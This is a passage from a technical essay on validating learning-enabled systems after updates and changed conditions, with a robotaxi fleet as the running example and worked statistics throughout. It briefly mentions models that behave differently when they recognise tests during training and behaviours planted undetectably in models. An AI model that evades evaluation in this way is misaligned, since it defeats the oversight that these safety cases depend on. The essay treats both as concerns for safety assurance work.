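The limit falls quickly to the old version's 1 in 1,000 and then stops, because the assessor has said nothing about how much better than that either version might be. More testing lowers it further only if the assessor adds another belief, such as some probability that the old version never fails. If that probability is 50%, 10,000 tests without a failure bring the limit down to 0.000037. An assessor might be able to justify such a belief for a short emergency-stop program, but would struggle to justify one for a pedestrian detector.

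Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using what is known about the old version as the prior for the new one, a shortcut that looks cautious. Suppose the old version fails either once in 10,000 demands (90% likely) or once in 10 (10% likely). Engineers then make a change that cuts the failure rate to 1 in 1,000 in the bad case and does nothing in the good case. After 1,000 clean tests, an assessor who used the old prior would rule out the bad case and expect a failure rate of 0.00010. But a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the bad case remains possible and the correct figure is 0.00014. The old prior gives too low a figure because testing would have exposed the bad system before the change but can easily miss the improved one.

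Confidence also falls with each update. If an assessor is 90% sure that each update is no worse than the last, and the doubts are independent, the chance that none of ten updates made the system worse is only about 35%. A fleet that updates every few weeks would reach ten updates within a year.

### Two vehicle studies from 2026

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the idea to a car that has driven through a winter without failing and will now be driven in summer in the same city. In their illustrative example, 14% of winter driving scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer, which they use to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to support the claim that it fails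 in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

They report that 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises the guaranteed confidence in the claim from 0.844 to 0.899. The ratio is plausible, but the confidence figures appear too high. The set of beliefs below satisfies all three of the assessor's statements.

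| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior belief | Chance of a clean record in both seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 0.887 |
| always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0 |
| never fails | just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.819 |
| just over 1 in 1,000 | the same | 10% | 0.301 |

The claim is true in the first two rows. Multiplying each belief by the chance in the last column gives a total of 0.621 for those rows and 0.112 for the other two, so the confidence in the claim is 0.621/0.733, or 0.847. A guaranteed minimum can't be higher than that. Without any winter driving, the same reasoning gives 0.827. The gain from 0.827 to 0.847 is equivalent to about 160 summer scenarios, so the conclusion that old evidence helps a little still holds. More winter driving wouldn't help much, because the car in the third row, which is perfect in winter and poor in summer, would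 pass any number of winter tests.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the software unchanged and left updates, the harder part of the problem for a taxi company, to future work.

The other study is about what the company must record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's next move or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and some logs record that it failed but not how. The missing detail matters only once a failure has occurred. In their example, a monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who takes the type into account needs about 10 trillion more.

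Worse, if the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor makes only one kind of mistake, confidence drops to zero and never recovers. A pessimist could then assume that every good monitor misses dangers but never intervenes needlessly, so a single needless intervention would prove that this monitor isn't good. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest value. They add that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the environment, so the log also needs to record the software version and conditions for each decision.

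### Changes agreed in advance

Medical regulators face the same question whenever a company retrains a diagnostic program. Most new devices in the United States reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which means at least as safe and effective. Repeating that process for every retraining would be slow, so in December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

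The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI devices dates from December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts. For a program that flags possible bleeding in brain scans, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining on scans from new scanner models, to miss fewer small bleeds |
| Modification protocol | Where the new scans come from, how the company retrains and tests the program, the scores it must reach, and how users learn of the update |
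| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the company will control the risks |

A plan can't cover a change in the device's intended use, such as going from flagging scans for a radiologist to making the diagnosis alone. An update that misses the required scores can't be released under the plan, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission. The guidance allows automatic updates, but each one must follow the protocol, so a plan would be difficult to apply to a device that changes with every patient and uses what it learns without testing it first.

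The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2024, most of them without a plan for changes after release. To write such a plan, a company has to know in advance what it will want to change and what test score will prove the change safe. This is easier for a scanner upgrade than for a fix to a failure nobody has seen yet.

An acceptance rule that compares each update only with the previous version can let performance decline gradually. If a plan accepts any update whose detection rate is at most one percentage point below the previous version's, ten updates could take the rate from 95% to 85%. Comparing every update with the originally approved version prevents this. Similarly, under US law, a manufacturer claiming that a new device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

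Testing many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If a company retrains a model 20 times without any real improvement, and each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The protocol therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

### Tests that develop with the system

A fixed test suite becomes less informative as engineers train a system to pass it. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, propose adapting the tests too, which they call scenario coevolution. A scenario records a situation, the system's behaviour in it, whether that behaviour met the goal, and a score. The suite grows alongside the system from the start of development. When engineers find situations that the system handles badly, they train it on them and then have to search for harder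 ones.

For the taxis, an early scenario might be a child stepping out from behind a parked car in daylight, with a required gap of 1 metre. Once the taxi passes this test reliably, the engineers keep the scenario in the suite and raise the required gap to 1.5 metres, or add a version at dusk. If the taxi unexpectedly handles a situation well, they record that too, so that they will notice if a later version loses the ability.

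Gabor and colleagues define a new test suite as at least as hard as an old one if, for each old scenario, the new suite contains one with at least as high a score and at least as strict a pass requirement. This definition doesn't compare the situations being tested, so a new suite could drop a scenario with a child behind a parked car and still count as at least as hard because it contains a demanding motorway scene. Their advice to keep old scenarios that are still valid matters more than the definition.

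The coevolution proposal also recommends that the final tests share as little data as possible with the suite that shaped the system, and that the system have less freedom to adapt after deployment than it had in the laboratory. The system should refer any need for a drastic change to a person first. The proposal is conceptual, so it does not measure how many failures coevolution would catch that a fixed suite would miss.

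Regression tests check that a change to ordinary software hasn't broken what used to work. Comparing average scores isn't enough to check this for a retrained model. If the old detector is right on 98% of 10,000 labelled scenes and the new one on 98.5%, errors fall from 200 to 150. But the new detector may have fixed 150 old errors and made 100 new ones. Those 100 scenes, which machine-learning engineers call negative flips, need to be examined individually, because the planner or the remote staff may have come to rely on the old detector getting them right.

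Failures found on the road belong in both the training data and the tests, which creates a risk of leakage. If frames from one video of a person carrying plywood appear in both, the detector can pass the test by memorizing the video. The company should put all the data from each incident in either the training set or the test set.

Testing language models requires a further adjustment because their answers vary between runs. If a good model passes each of 500 tests 99% of the time, it passes all of them in a single run less than 1% of the time. Developers therefore have to repeat each test and set a minimum pass rate for it, instead of treating every failure as a regression.

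### Detecting drift

Tests before an update can't reveal that the street has changed since. For that, the company can follow some number that should stay stable, such as how often the camera and radar disagree about an object. Suppose engineers scale the daily figure, x, so that in normal conditions it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A long-established method called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum") adds up the excess:

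S = max(0, previous S + x − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting 0.5 makes S drift back to zero on ordinary days. If the next six values are 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8, 1.1 and 1.6, then S is 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6, 3.2 and 4.3. No single day is extraordinary, but with h = 4 the alarm goes off on the sixth.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection. A standard approximation gives these averages:

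| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | Days to detect a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 | 38 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 84 |

If each signal gives one false alarm in 938 days on average, a company that watches 100 such signals, one for each district and sensor, would get one about every nine days. Raising h to 8 cuts that to about two a year, but adds six days to the time it takes to notice a large change and more than six weeks to the time it takes to notice a small one. These figures assume that the days are independent. A week of rain raises the disagreement on all seven days, so false alarms will be more frequent in practice.

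An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the system has become less safe. New advertising on buses might set it off harmlessly, while a rare but deadly change, such as a new kind of cargo bike that the detector always misses, may barely move a daily average. Measuring the detector's actual errors would be better, but people must first label new images, which delays the results.

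### Simplex and its switching rule

Drift detection takes days, which is too slow for failures that unfold within a second. The Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, handles these with two controllers. An advanced controller, which may contain learned components, normally runs the system, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A decision module switches control to the simple controller before the system leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. The company can update the advanced controller without verifying it again, because safety depends on the simple controller and the decision module.

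For a taxi, the simple controller might just brake. At 50 kilometres an hour, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the taxi needs 16.1 metres to stop. The decision module has to switch sooner than that to allow for delays. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the brakes take another tenth of a second to act. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during those 0.2 seconds. The taxi would cover 2.8 metres and reach 52 kilometres an hour, from which it needs 17.5 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch when the gap falls to 20.3 metres.

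That figure depends on how hard the taxi can brake. It rises to 23.8 metres on a wet road, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, and to 37.8 metres on a slippery one, with braking at 3. A taxi that follows the car in front by 1.5 seconds has a gap of 20.8 metres. If the rule assumes that the car ahead could stop instantly, the dry-road setting barely allows normal driving, and the wet-road setting makes the taxi brake constantly. Engineers can relax the rule by assuming that the car ahead also needs time to stop, but safety then depends on a prediction about another driver. The simple controller is easy to verify, so most of the difficulty lies in the switching rule, which has to be cautious enough to be safe and permissive enough to let the advanced controller work.

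The rule also depends on a measurement of the gap. If that measurement comes from the same learned detector that feeds the planner, and the detector misses a pedestrian, both controllers will drive on. Simplex protects against bad decisions much better than against bad perception, unless the decision module has its own sensors.

Operating data can't easily show whether a rule is too cautious. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. Engineers have to reconstruct that outcome, usually in simulation.

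This arrangement is practical where the physics is well understood. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) puts two layers around a learned controller that turns a spacecraft to face a chosen direction. A "watchdog" examines activity inside the neural network to predict when its performance will degrade, and guardrails enforce hard limits on the spacecraft's behaviour. The paper describes a "trust gap" in which engineers don't trust such systems enough to test them in orbit, but can't come to trust them without those tests. Guardrails help close this gap because they can keep a bad command during a test from ending the mission. Direction control is also an easier and safer place to start, because it has three degrees of freedom instead of six and pointing the wrong way for a while is less dangerous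 than a collision.

In such problems, engineers can write equations for the motion and find the recoverable region, for instance with the Lyapunov functions that also prove learning controllers stable. For open-ended tasks, they usually have neither the equations nor a simple controller. Stopping is the obvious fallback for a taxi, but it can be dangerous on a tram crossing or in a motorway lane. An AI agent halfway through moving a company's database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing, and no fallback can recall an email the agent has sent. Developers can require approval before irreversible steps or confine the agent to a copy of the data. These measures are useful partial versions of Simplex, but somebody must still recognise which steps are irreversible, and a verified program could take over an arbitrary office task only if it could do that task itself.

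### Assurance cases that follow the system

An assurance case written for release usually assumes that the system and its surroundings will stay as described. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that updating these cases is mostly manual, costly and error-prone, and that analyses of a change tend to mark more of the old evidence as invalid than necessary.

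One remedy is to attach a measurable indicator to each claim. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes these safety performance indicators as a known way to monitor whether the claims in a vehicle's safety argument still hold, and treats the argument as something engineers revise throughout operation. For example, the taxis' case might claim that the fleet averages at most four dangerously close passes to pedestrians a month. If the true average is four, the probability of ten or more in a month is 0.8%, so that many would be a good reason to reopen the claim. A month with few near misses would be weaker evidence that the taxis are safe, because near misses may not predict the rare collisions that matter most.

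Abeywickrama and colleagues have built part of a system for doing this automatically. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store, slows down when the dose passes one threshold and stops when it passes a second. Engineers check a mathematical model of the robot, and a software tool turns the results into a structured argument. If the requirements or results change, the tool regenerates the affected parts. In the full design, each claim would also have links to runtime monitors, a minimum confidence score and an estimate of what new evidence would cost. A monitor's alarm would reopen the claim, and after an update the system would list which claims are still valid, which are invalid and which are uncertain.

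So far they have implemented only the stage before deployment, and the tool automates updates from only one of the two verification programs they use. The larger objection is that any difference between the model and the robot carries over into the regenerated argument. For example, if the model omits a worn wheel, the tool will produce an argument that is tidy and up to date but wrong.

An earlier prototype calculated confidence from live data. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway using a neural network to estimate its distance from the centreline. A program combines the network's estimates with the camera images and the aircraft's earlier positions to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line. A separate monitor flags unfamiliar images so that the program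 relies on them less. A falling probability could trigger a stop. The paper suggests that these probabilities should guide machines during a mission, while people revise the written argument between missions, since its purpose is to convince people.

This division of labour is sensible, but the number is only as reliable as the model that produces it. Asaadi and colleagues built their model from simulated runs in the same environments that supplied the network's training data. On a runway unlike any in those environments, the network and the program that checks it could both be wrong.

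In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs, since a model that can use tools may already cause harm during training. Such a case is hard to make because the model doesn't exist when the run starts. The evidence has to come from earlier models and smaller runs, and arguing that it carries over is another "no worse than before" claim, this time about a system that its developers are deliberately making more capable. Testing during the run would help, provided that the tests are frequent enough to catch a new ability before the model uses it and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises them. The containment around the model (its network access, permissions and monitoring) is easier to make a case for, because it changes less and conventional methods apply to much of it.

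Another, older objection to safety cases in general is that people who already believe a system is safe tend to write arguments that agree with them. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work. An AI company that writes and judges its own case when an expensive training run depends on the result has at least as strong an incentive to find that the run can go ahead. Independent reviewers with the power to stop the run would reduce that risk, but only if they can see the same evidence as the developer.

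## What a theory of validation would have to supply

Old test results support a claim about a new system only if a further premise holds, such as "the update made nothing worse". Engineers usually defend these premises case by case. With a general theory, they would know which premises are strong enough and how to check them.

In the notation used earlier, a company has tested system M on n runs from the disturbance model p(x), and none of them violated the specification ψ. It now wants to release an updated system, M′, into new conditions, p′(x), and claim that

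P(a run of M′ violates ψ) ≤ b, with x drawn from p′

A theory of validation would have to establish what else must be true for the n results to support this claim, and whether anyone can check it before M′ enters service. If neither the system nor the conditions have changed, random sampling is enough, and the 3/b rule gives the limit. If either has changed, the record alone doesn't support any limit, because M′ might crash on every trip.

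### When a set of tests is adequate

Software researchers began with the narrower problem of deciding when a program has passed enough tests to be called correct. Edsger Dijkstra claimed in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In 1975, Goodenough and Gerhart replied in *Toward a theory of test data selection* with a proof that properly structured tests can show the absence of bugs.

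Their proof concerns a test criterion, which is a rule for what counts as a thorough set of tests. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, defines the two properties the proof needs. A criterion is reliable if a program always passes either all the test sets that satisfy it or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one of those sets reveals it. Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and a program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program had an error, some such set would reveal it, so every such set would, including the one the program passed. The program must therefore be correct.

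The braking program from the discussion of fault localisation has a faulty wet-road line. It works on a dry road but brakes too late on a wet one at 40 kilometres an hour or more.

| Criterion | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Any two tests on a dry road | yes, every set passes | no |
| Any two tests | no, some sets pass and others fail | yes |
| Two tests, one of them on a wet road at 40 km/h or more | yes, every set fails | yes |

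Only the third criterion would be useful, and choosing it requires knowing roughly where the fault is. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion meets both requirements in general. Reliability is of little use by itself because, as the first row shows, a criterion that misses the error every time is still reliable.

Budd and Angluin found a more workable approach in 1982. In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, Bergadano and Gunetti later turned it into a procedure for generating tests. The tester lists alternative programs, at least one of which is correct. A set of tests is adequate if it distinguishes the program being tested from every alternative that behaves differently. If the program passes every test in an adequate set, it must be equivalent to the correct alternative.

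For instance, a tester might be sure that the programmer either multiplied the dry braking distance by 1.2, divided it by 1.2, or forgot the wet-road adjustment. For a dry distance of 12 metres, the three programs give 14.4, 10 and 12 metres on a wet road, so a single wet-road test shows which program the tester has. One test is enough only because there are so few alternatives. If every possible program is an alternative, the tester has to try every input, because for any untested input, some program differs from the tested one on that input alone.

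A pedestrian detector is much closer to that extreme. The alternatives are all the networks that training might have produced, and the experiments on underspecification found that such networks can have equal test scores but behave differently. Nobody can list all these networks, let alone find images that distinguish them all.

Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, took another route and set out eight properties that any rule for adequate testing should have. Some are obvious, such as the requirement that extra tests never make an adequate set inadequate. The others mostly limit what a tester can carry over from one program to another:

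- Adequate tests of a whole program may be inadequate for one of its parts. A sorting routine might only ever receive lists that are already sorted.
- Adequate tests of the parts may be inadequate for the whole, because the parts interact.
- Two programs that compute the same function may need different tests.
- So may two programs with the same structure whose constants or operators differ.

The last property fits a retrained network well, since the network has the same code as before but different constants. Weyuker claims only that some such pairs of programs need different tests, so a company can't cite unchanged code as a general reason for reusing old tests.

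She also argued that adequacy shouldn't depend on how people expect to use a program, because features that nobody is expected to use tend to get used anyway. Her concern is fair when a system is tested only with a disturbance model built from past trips. But following her advice removes the main reason for testing common situations more than rare ones.

Critics objected that Weyuker's axioms couldn't distinguish between most of the criteria in use, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear exactly how any criterion relates to the reliability of the tested software. Adequacy theory is therefore better at showing which inferences are unsafe than at supporting new ones. Its most useful lesson, from Budd and Angluin, is that a tester can draw conclusions about untested inputs only by ruling out most of the ways the system could behave.

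### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory tries to do this with probability instead of certainty. *Using Statistical Learning Theory to Rationalize System Model Identification and Validation* (Guergachi and Patry) proposed it as a basis for validating models of complex engineering systems, because existing procedures were inadequate for many of them. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) compares deciding when to stop testing with deciding how many examples a learner needs.

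Weyuker suggested in 1983 that a set of tests is sufficient if a learning program can use it to infer an accurate model of the system. But Walkinshaw and colleagues point out that checking the model takes a second set of tests, which the tester has no more reason to trust than the first.

Drawing the examples at random avoids the circle. Suppose a learner can choose among N possible models and picks one that makes no mistakes on n random examples. Any particular model with a true error rate above b has at most an e^(−bn) chance of such a record, as in the derivation of the 3/b rule. With N models to choose from, the chance that at least one bad model looks perfect is at most N·e^(−bn). Setting this to 5% gives

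b = (ln N + 3) / n

If N is 1, this is the 3/b rule. The extra term, ln N, accounts for choosing the model after seeing the data.

Even a small neural network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. If the network makes no mistakes on a million training images, the formula limits its error rate to 2,200%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Lowering it to 1% would take about 2.2 billion training images. Classifying 300 fresh images without a mistake would support the same 1% limit, because nobody used those images to choose the network.

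The bound improves if engineers can compress the network. If the compression scheme is fixed in advance, a network that fits into 10,000 bits has an ln N of about 6,900, and a million images give a bound of 0.7%. But this bound applies to the compressed network, not necessarily to the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes this point about the language model LLaMA 2, for which an earlier bound covers a version with two bits per parameter.

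Choosing a prompt instead of parameters is another way to reduce N, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies bounds of this kind. For prompts of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln N is 216. If a prompt made no errors on 1,000 examples, the simple formula would bound its error rate at 22%. Longer prompts soon make the bound vacuous again, so the paper uses prior information about which prompts are likely to work.

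The most recent bounds for language models do better than guessing, but not by much. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports these results, where a lower number of bits means better prediction of the next word or fragment:

| Model | Random guessing | Measured loss | Bound from 32,000 examples | Bound from 200,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 |
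| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 6.43 | 15.42 | 13.60 |

A loss of k bits is equivalent to guessing evenly among 2^k options. Random guessing for GPT-2 means choosing among about 50,000 options, so the bound of 20.11 bits is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing. The bound of 14.84 bits is better than random guessing, but it guarantees only that the model does as well as guessing among 29,000 options. The model's measured performance is equivalent to guessing among 165, so a developer would learn almost nothing from that guarantee. Even a tight bound on average loss would provide little information about rare failures, such as helping with one harmful request in a million.

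Walkinshaw and colleagues get a more practical result by seeking a weaker guarantee. They give an upper bound on the number of random tests needed before further tests from the same source will rarely reach new code. A tester can calculate this bound before running any tests. They checked it on 7,198 units of Java code and an automated driver in a simulator. However, tests can reach code without showing that it works.

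None of these results covers changed conditions. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, notes that most statistical learning guarantees assume the environment stays the same.

### A bound for changed conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens without that assumption. Call the conditions that supplied the labelled data the source, S, and the new conditions the target, T. For any model h in a class H of models that give yes-or-no answers,

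ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's error rate in the source. Half the divergence, ½d, is the most that the rate of disagreement between any two models in H changes from source to target. The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single model in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. When h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so h's error in the target is at most h*'s error there plus the rate at which they disagree there. That rate is at most ½d higher than in the source. In the source, the two models can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

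If the taxi company moves to a second city, the source error might be 2%, half the divergence 5% and the joint error 1%, so the detector would be wrong on at most 8% of images there. The company needs different data to calculate each term.

| Term | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Source error | labelled images from the old city |
| Half the divergence | unlabelled images from both cities |
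| Joint error | labelled images from both cities |

*Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) notes that finite samples are enough to estimate the divergence. Human drivers could collect the images in the new city. But the company can't yet collect images of future conditions, such as next winter's streets, so it would have to guess even the divergence for those.

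The joint error is the harder problem. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) acknowledges that nobody can control or estimate the corresponding term in its bound without labels from the target, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "inestimable". If the company labels enough images from the new city to estimate λ, it can also use those labels to measure the detector's error there directly, so it no longer needs the bound.

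Assuming that λ is small can be a serious mistake. Suppose a flashing amber light means "proceed with care" in the old city and "stop" in the new one, and appears in 4% of images in both. A network that decides whether to stop could make no errors in the old city, and the images from the two cities could look exactly alike. The first two terms are then zero, yet the network is wrong on 4% of images in the new city. Any model that uses only the image must get those lights wrong in one city or the other, so λ is 4%.

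Stronger assumptions don't make the problem easy either. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the number of examples needed can grow without limit with the size of the domain, even if source and target are closely related and a simple model fits the target perfectly. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, however. The bound assumes that the target T is fixed, but T may depend on the model the company releases, as in the retraining loop for bridge delays.

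### Contracts between components

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a good method for dealing with change in written software. Each component has a contract stating what it guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. In the taxi's braking budget, for example, the planner's contract assumes that the detector reports on time, and the brakes' contract assumes that the planner's order arrives on time. If each assumption follows from another component's guarantee, engineers can derive a stopping distance for the whole taxi without analysing all its parts together.

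This also covers future versions. If a supplier changes the brakes, engineers check the new brakes against the old contract, and the rest of the argument still holds. Well-tested parts can form a badly tested whole, as Weyuker pointed out, but the contracts avoid this problem by stating what each part needs from the others.

Contracts that depend on each other in a circle require some care. Suppose two taxis on a road each have a contract to stay in their lane at the next moment, provided the other has stayed in its lane so far. If both start in their lanes and meet their contracts, they will stay there. But if two taxis meet in a narrow street and each has a contract to move once the other has moved, both can meet their contracts without ever moving. The circular argument works for the first pair because each step depends only on earlier ones, and because the contracts require that something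 bad never happens, not that something good eventually does.

Stability proofs for adaptive controllers also work as contracts, with assumptions about the plant and its disturbances. Learned perception is much harder to fit into a contract. A contract for the detector might require it to report a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds if the pedestrian is within 40 metres, in adequate light and at least half visible. The software can't check these assumptions about the street directly, because it receives only pixels. For example, the taxi can't easily tell whether a pedestrian is half visible, because it relies on the detector to find pedestrians in the first place.

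The guarantee is also a problem, because no detector succeeds every time, so the contract can specify only a probability of success. These probabilities can be combined to some extent. If each of 50 components breaks its contract on at most one trip in 10,000, then at most one trip in 200 involves a broken contract, whether or not the failures are independent. But each figure comes from tests in particular conditions and may not hold in other conditions or after retraining.

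Topcu and colleagues make a similar point about whole systems. They argue that a system's assurance argument is useful only in the context it was written for, and they want its writers to state how sensitive it is to changes in that context. A contract does this well only if somebody can tell when its assumptions no longer hold.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Henry Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. People sometimes take this to mean that they can't verify software at all, but the theorem doesn't rule out verifying particular programs.

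For example, suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs "accelerate". To find out whether some program P ever finishes, one could write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and then outputs "accelerate". Running the checker on this new program would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

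Despite the theorem, engineers can prove properties of particular programs, use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", or write programs in a restricted form that is easy to check. The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network with a finite set of possible inputs, because one could in principle test them all. For greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, that would mean testing about 10^24,082 images, which is far too many in practice. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the general case, although people can still limit what those programs can do.

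In *Towards TCS Concepts for Characterizing Expertise in Learning Systems Validation* (1998), Grieser, Jantke and Lange proved a result about learners that receive the values of an unknown function one at a time, f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and after each value guess a program that computes the function. A learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program. A validator chooses test functions, watches the guesses and judges whether the learner can do its job.

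They ask how much expertise a validator needs to judge every possible learner on every learning problem that some learner could solve. They answer that this takes exactly enough expertise to learn, by the same standard, every computable function that gives an answer for every input. No computer program can do that. Informally, they say that anyone who can validate certain learning devices can also replace them.

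The proof concerns a validator that must be able to judge all learners, over an unlimited time, on whether they end up exactly right. It doesn't apply to a company that needs to judge one particular taxi or language model and can tolerate a small rate of error. Checking a single answer can also be far easier than producing it. For example, a person can confirm that a list is in order without knowing how to sort one. The result is therefore a good reason to check outputs as they appear, where possible, instead of trying to validate the learner once and for all.

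Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no efficient black-box test will detect.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems around proofs from the start. This requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification in the same terms, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

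This approach is attractive because the proof doesn't have to explain how the AI works. For the taxi, a learned planner could propose a route through a junction along with a proof that no allowed movement of the other road users leads to a collision. A small, fixed program would check the proof and reject the route if the proof failed. The company could retrain the planner as often as it liked, since a worse planner would have more routes rejected but no unsafe ones accepted. In terms of the original question, M′ could differ from M in any way, and p′ could be anything that the world model allows.

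AI is also making proofs easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Newer models would probably do better.

These results are about proving, but critics worry mainly about the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof applies to a symbolic model, not to the world, and that nobody has models detailed enough for the most serious threats. The proposal's supporters can reply that the model may include uncertainty and err on the side of caution. But if the model allows every pedestrian to do anything, almost every route will be rejected, and if it excludes unlikely behaviour,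 the exclusions have to be right. The taxi also has to locate the pedestrians, which brings back the problem of the detector's contract.

A convincing success would therefore be a proven limit for a working system, with the world model fixed and published beforehand. For the taxis, that might be a limit on collisions in one district that holds for a year, despite several software updates and weather that the model's builders hadn't recorded. The limit would have to be low enough to matter without being so strict that the taxis couldn't finish their trips.

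### Statistical assurance from operation

Researchers who rely on operating records don't need a model of pedestrians or an explanation of the neural network. Driving on real streets exposes the system to disturbances, including ones nobody imagined, and researchers can calculate how much a given record proves. Waymo's injury record is the strongest evidence so far about a large learned system in public use, and verification has not established anything comparable.

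Its weakness is the step from M to M′. Recent work has made that step more precise, but it still requires a judgement. In the 2026 study of winter and summer driving, for example, the assessor could reuse the winter record only after stating some confidence that summer was no worse. OpenAI's simulated deployments avoid part of the problem by testing the new model itself, but they haven't clearly done better than assuming that nothing has changed.

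More data from the old version can't justify the premise that the new one is no worse. But engineers could check such premises as a group, because a fleet that updates every few weeks provides many examples. Before each update, the company would publish a 95% upper limit on the rate of some event that is common enough to measure precisely afterwards, such as hard braking. Over 60 updates, the true rate should exceed the limit about three times or fewer. If the method works as claimed and the updates are independent, there is only about a 3% chance that the rate exceeds the limit seven or more times.

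The method would succeed if the limits passed this test and were clearly tighter than those from the new version's own tests alone. That would show that the company's judgements about its updates are trustworthy for common events. It would be weaker evidence about fatal crashes, since an update could reduce hard braking and still add a rare, deadly fault. A company can also apply the method only after enough updates have gone into service, which is a serious limitation if one bad release could cause a catastrophe.

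### A science of how training produces behaviour

If researchers understood why training produces one behaviour and not another, they could rule out most of the alternative behaviours that make testing so weak. This would address the cause of the problem, whereas operating records show only its effects. For example, researchers might know that a certain change to the training images can't affect how the detector responds to cyclists, so the old cyclist tests would still be valid.

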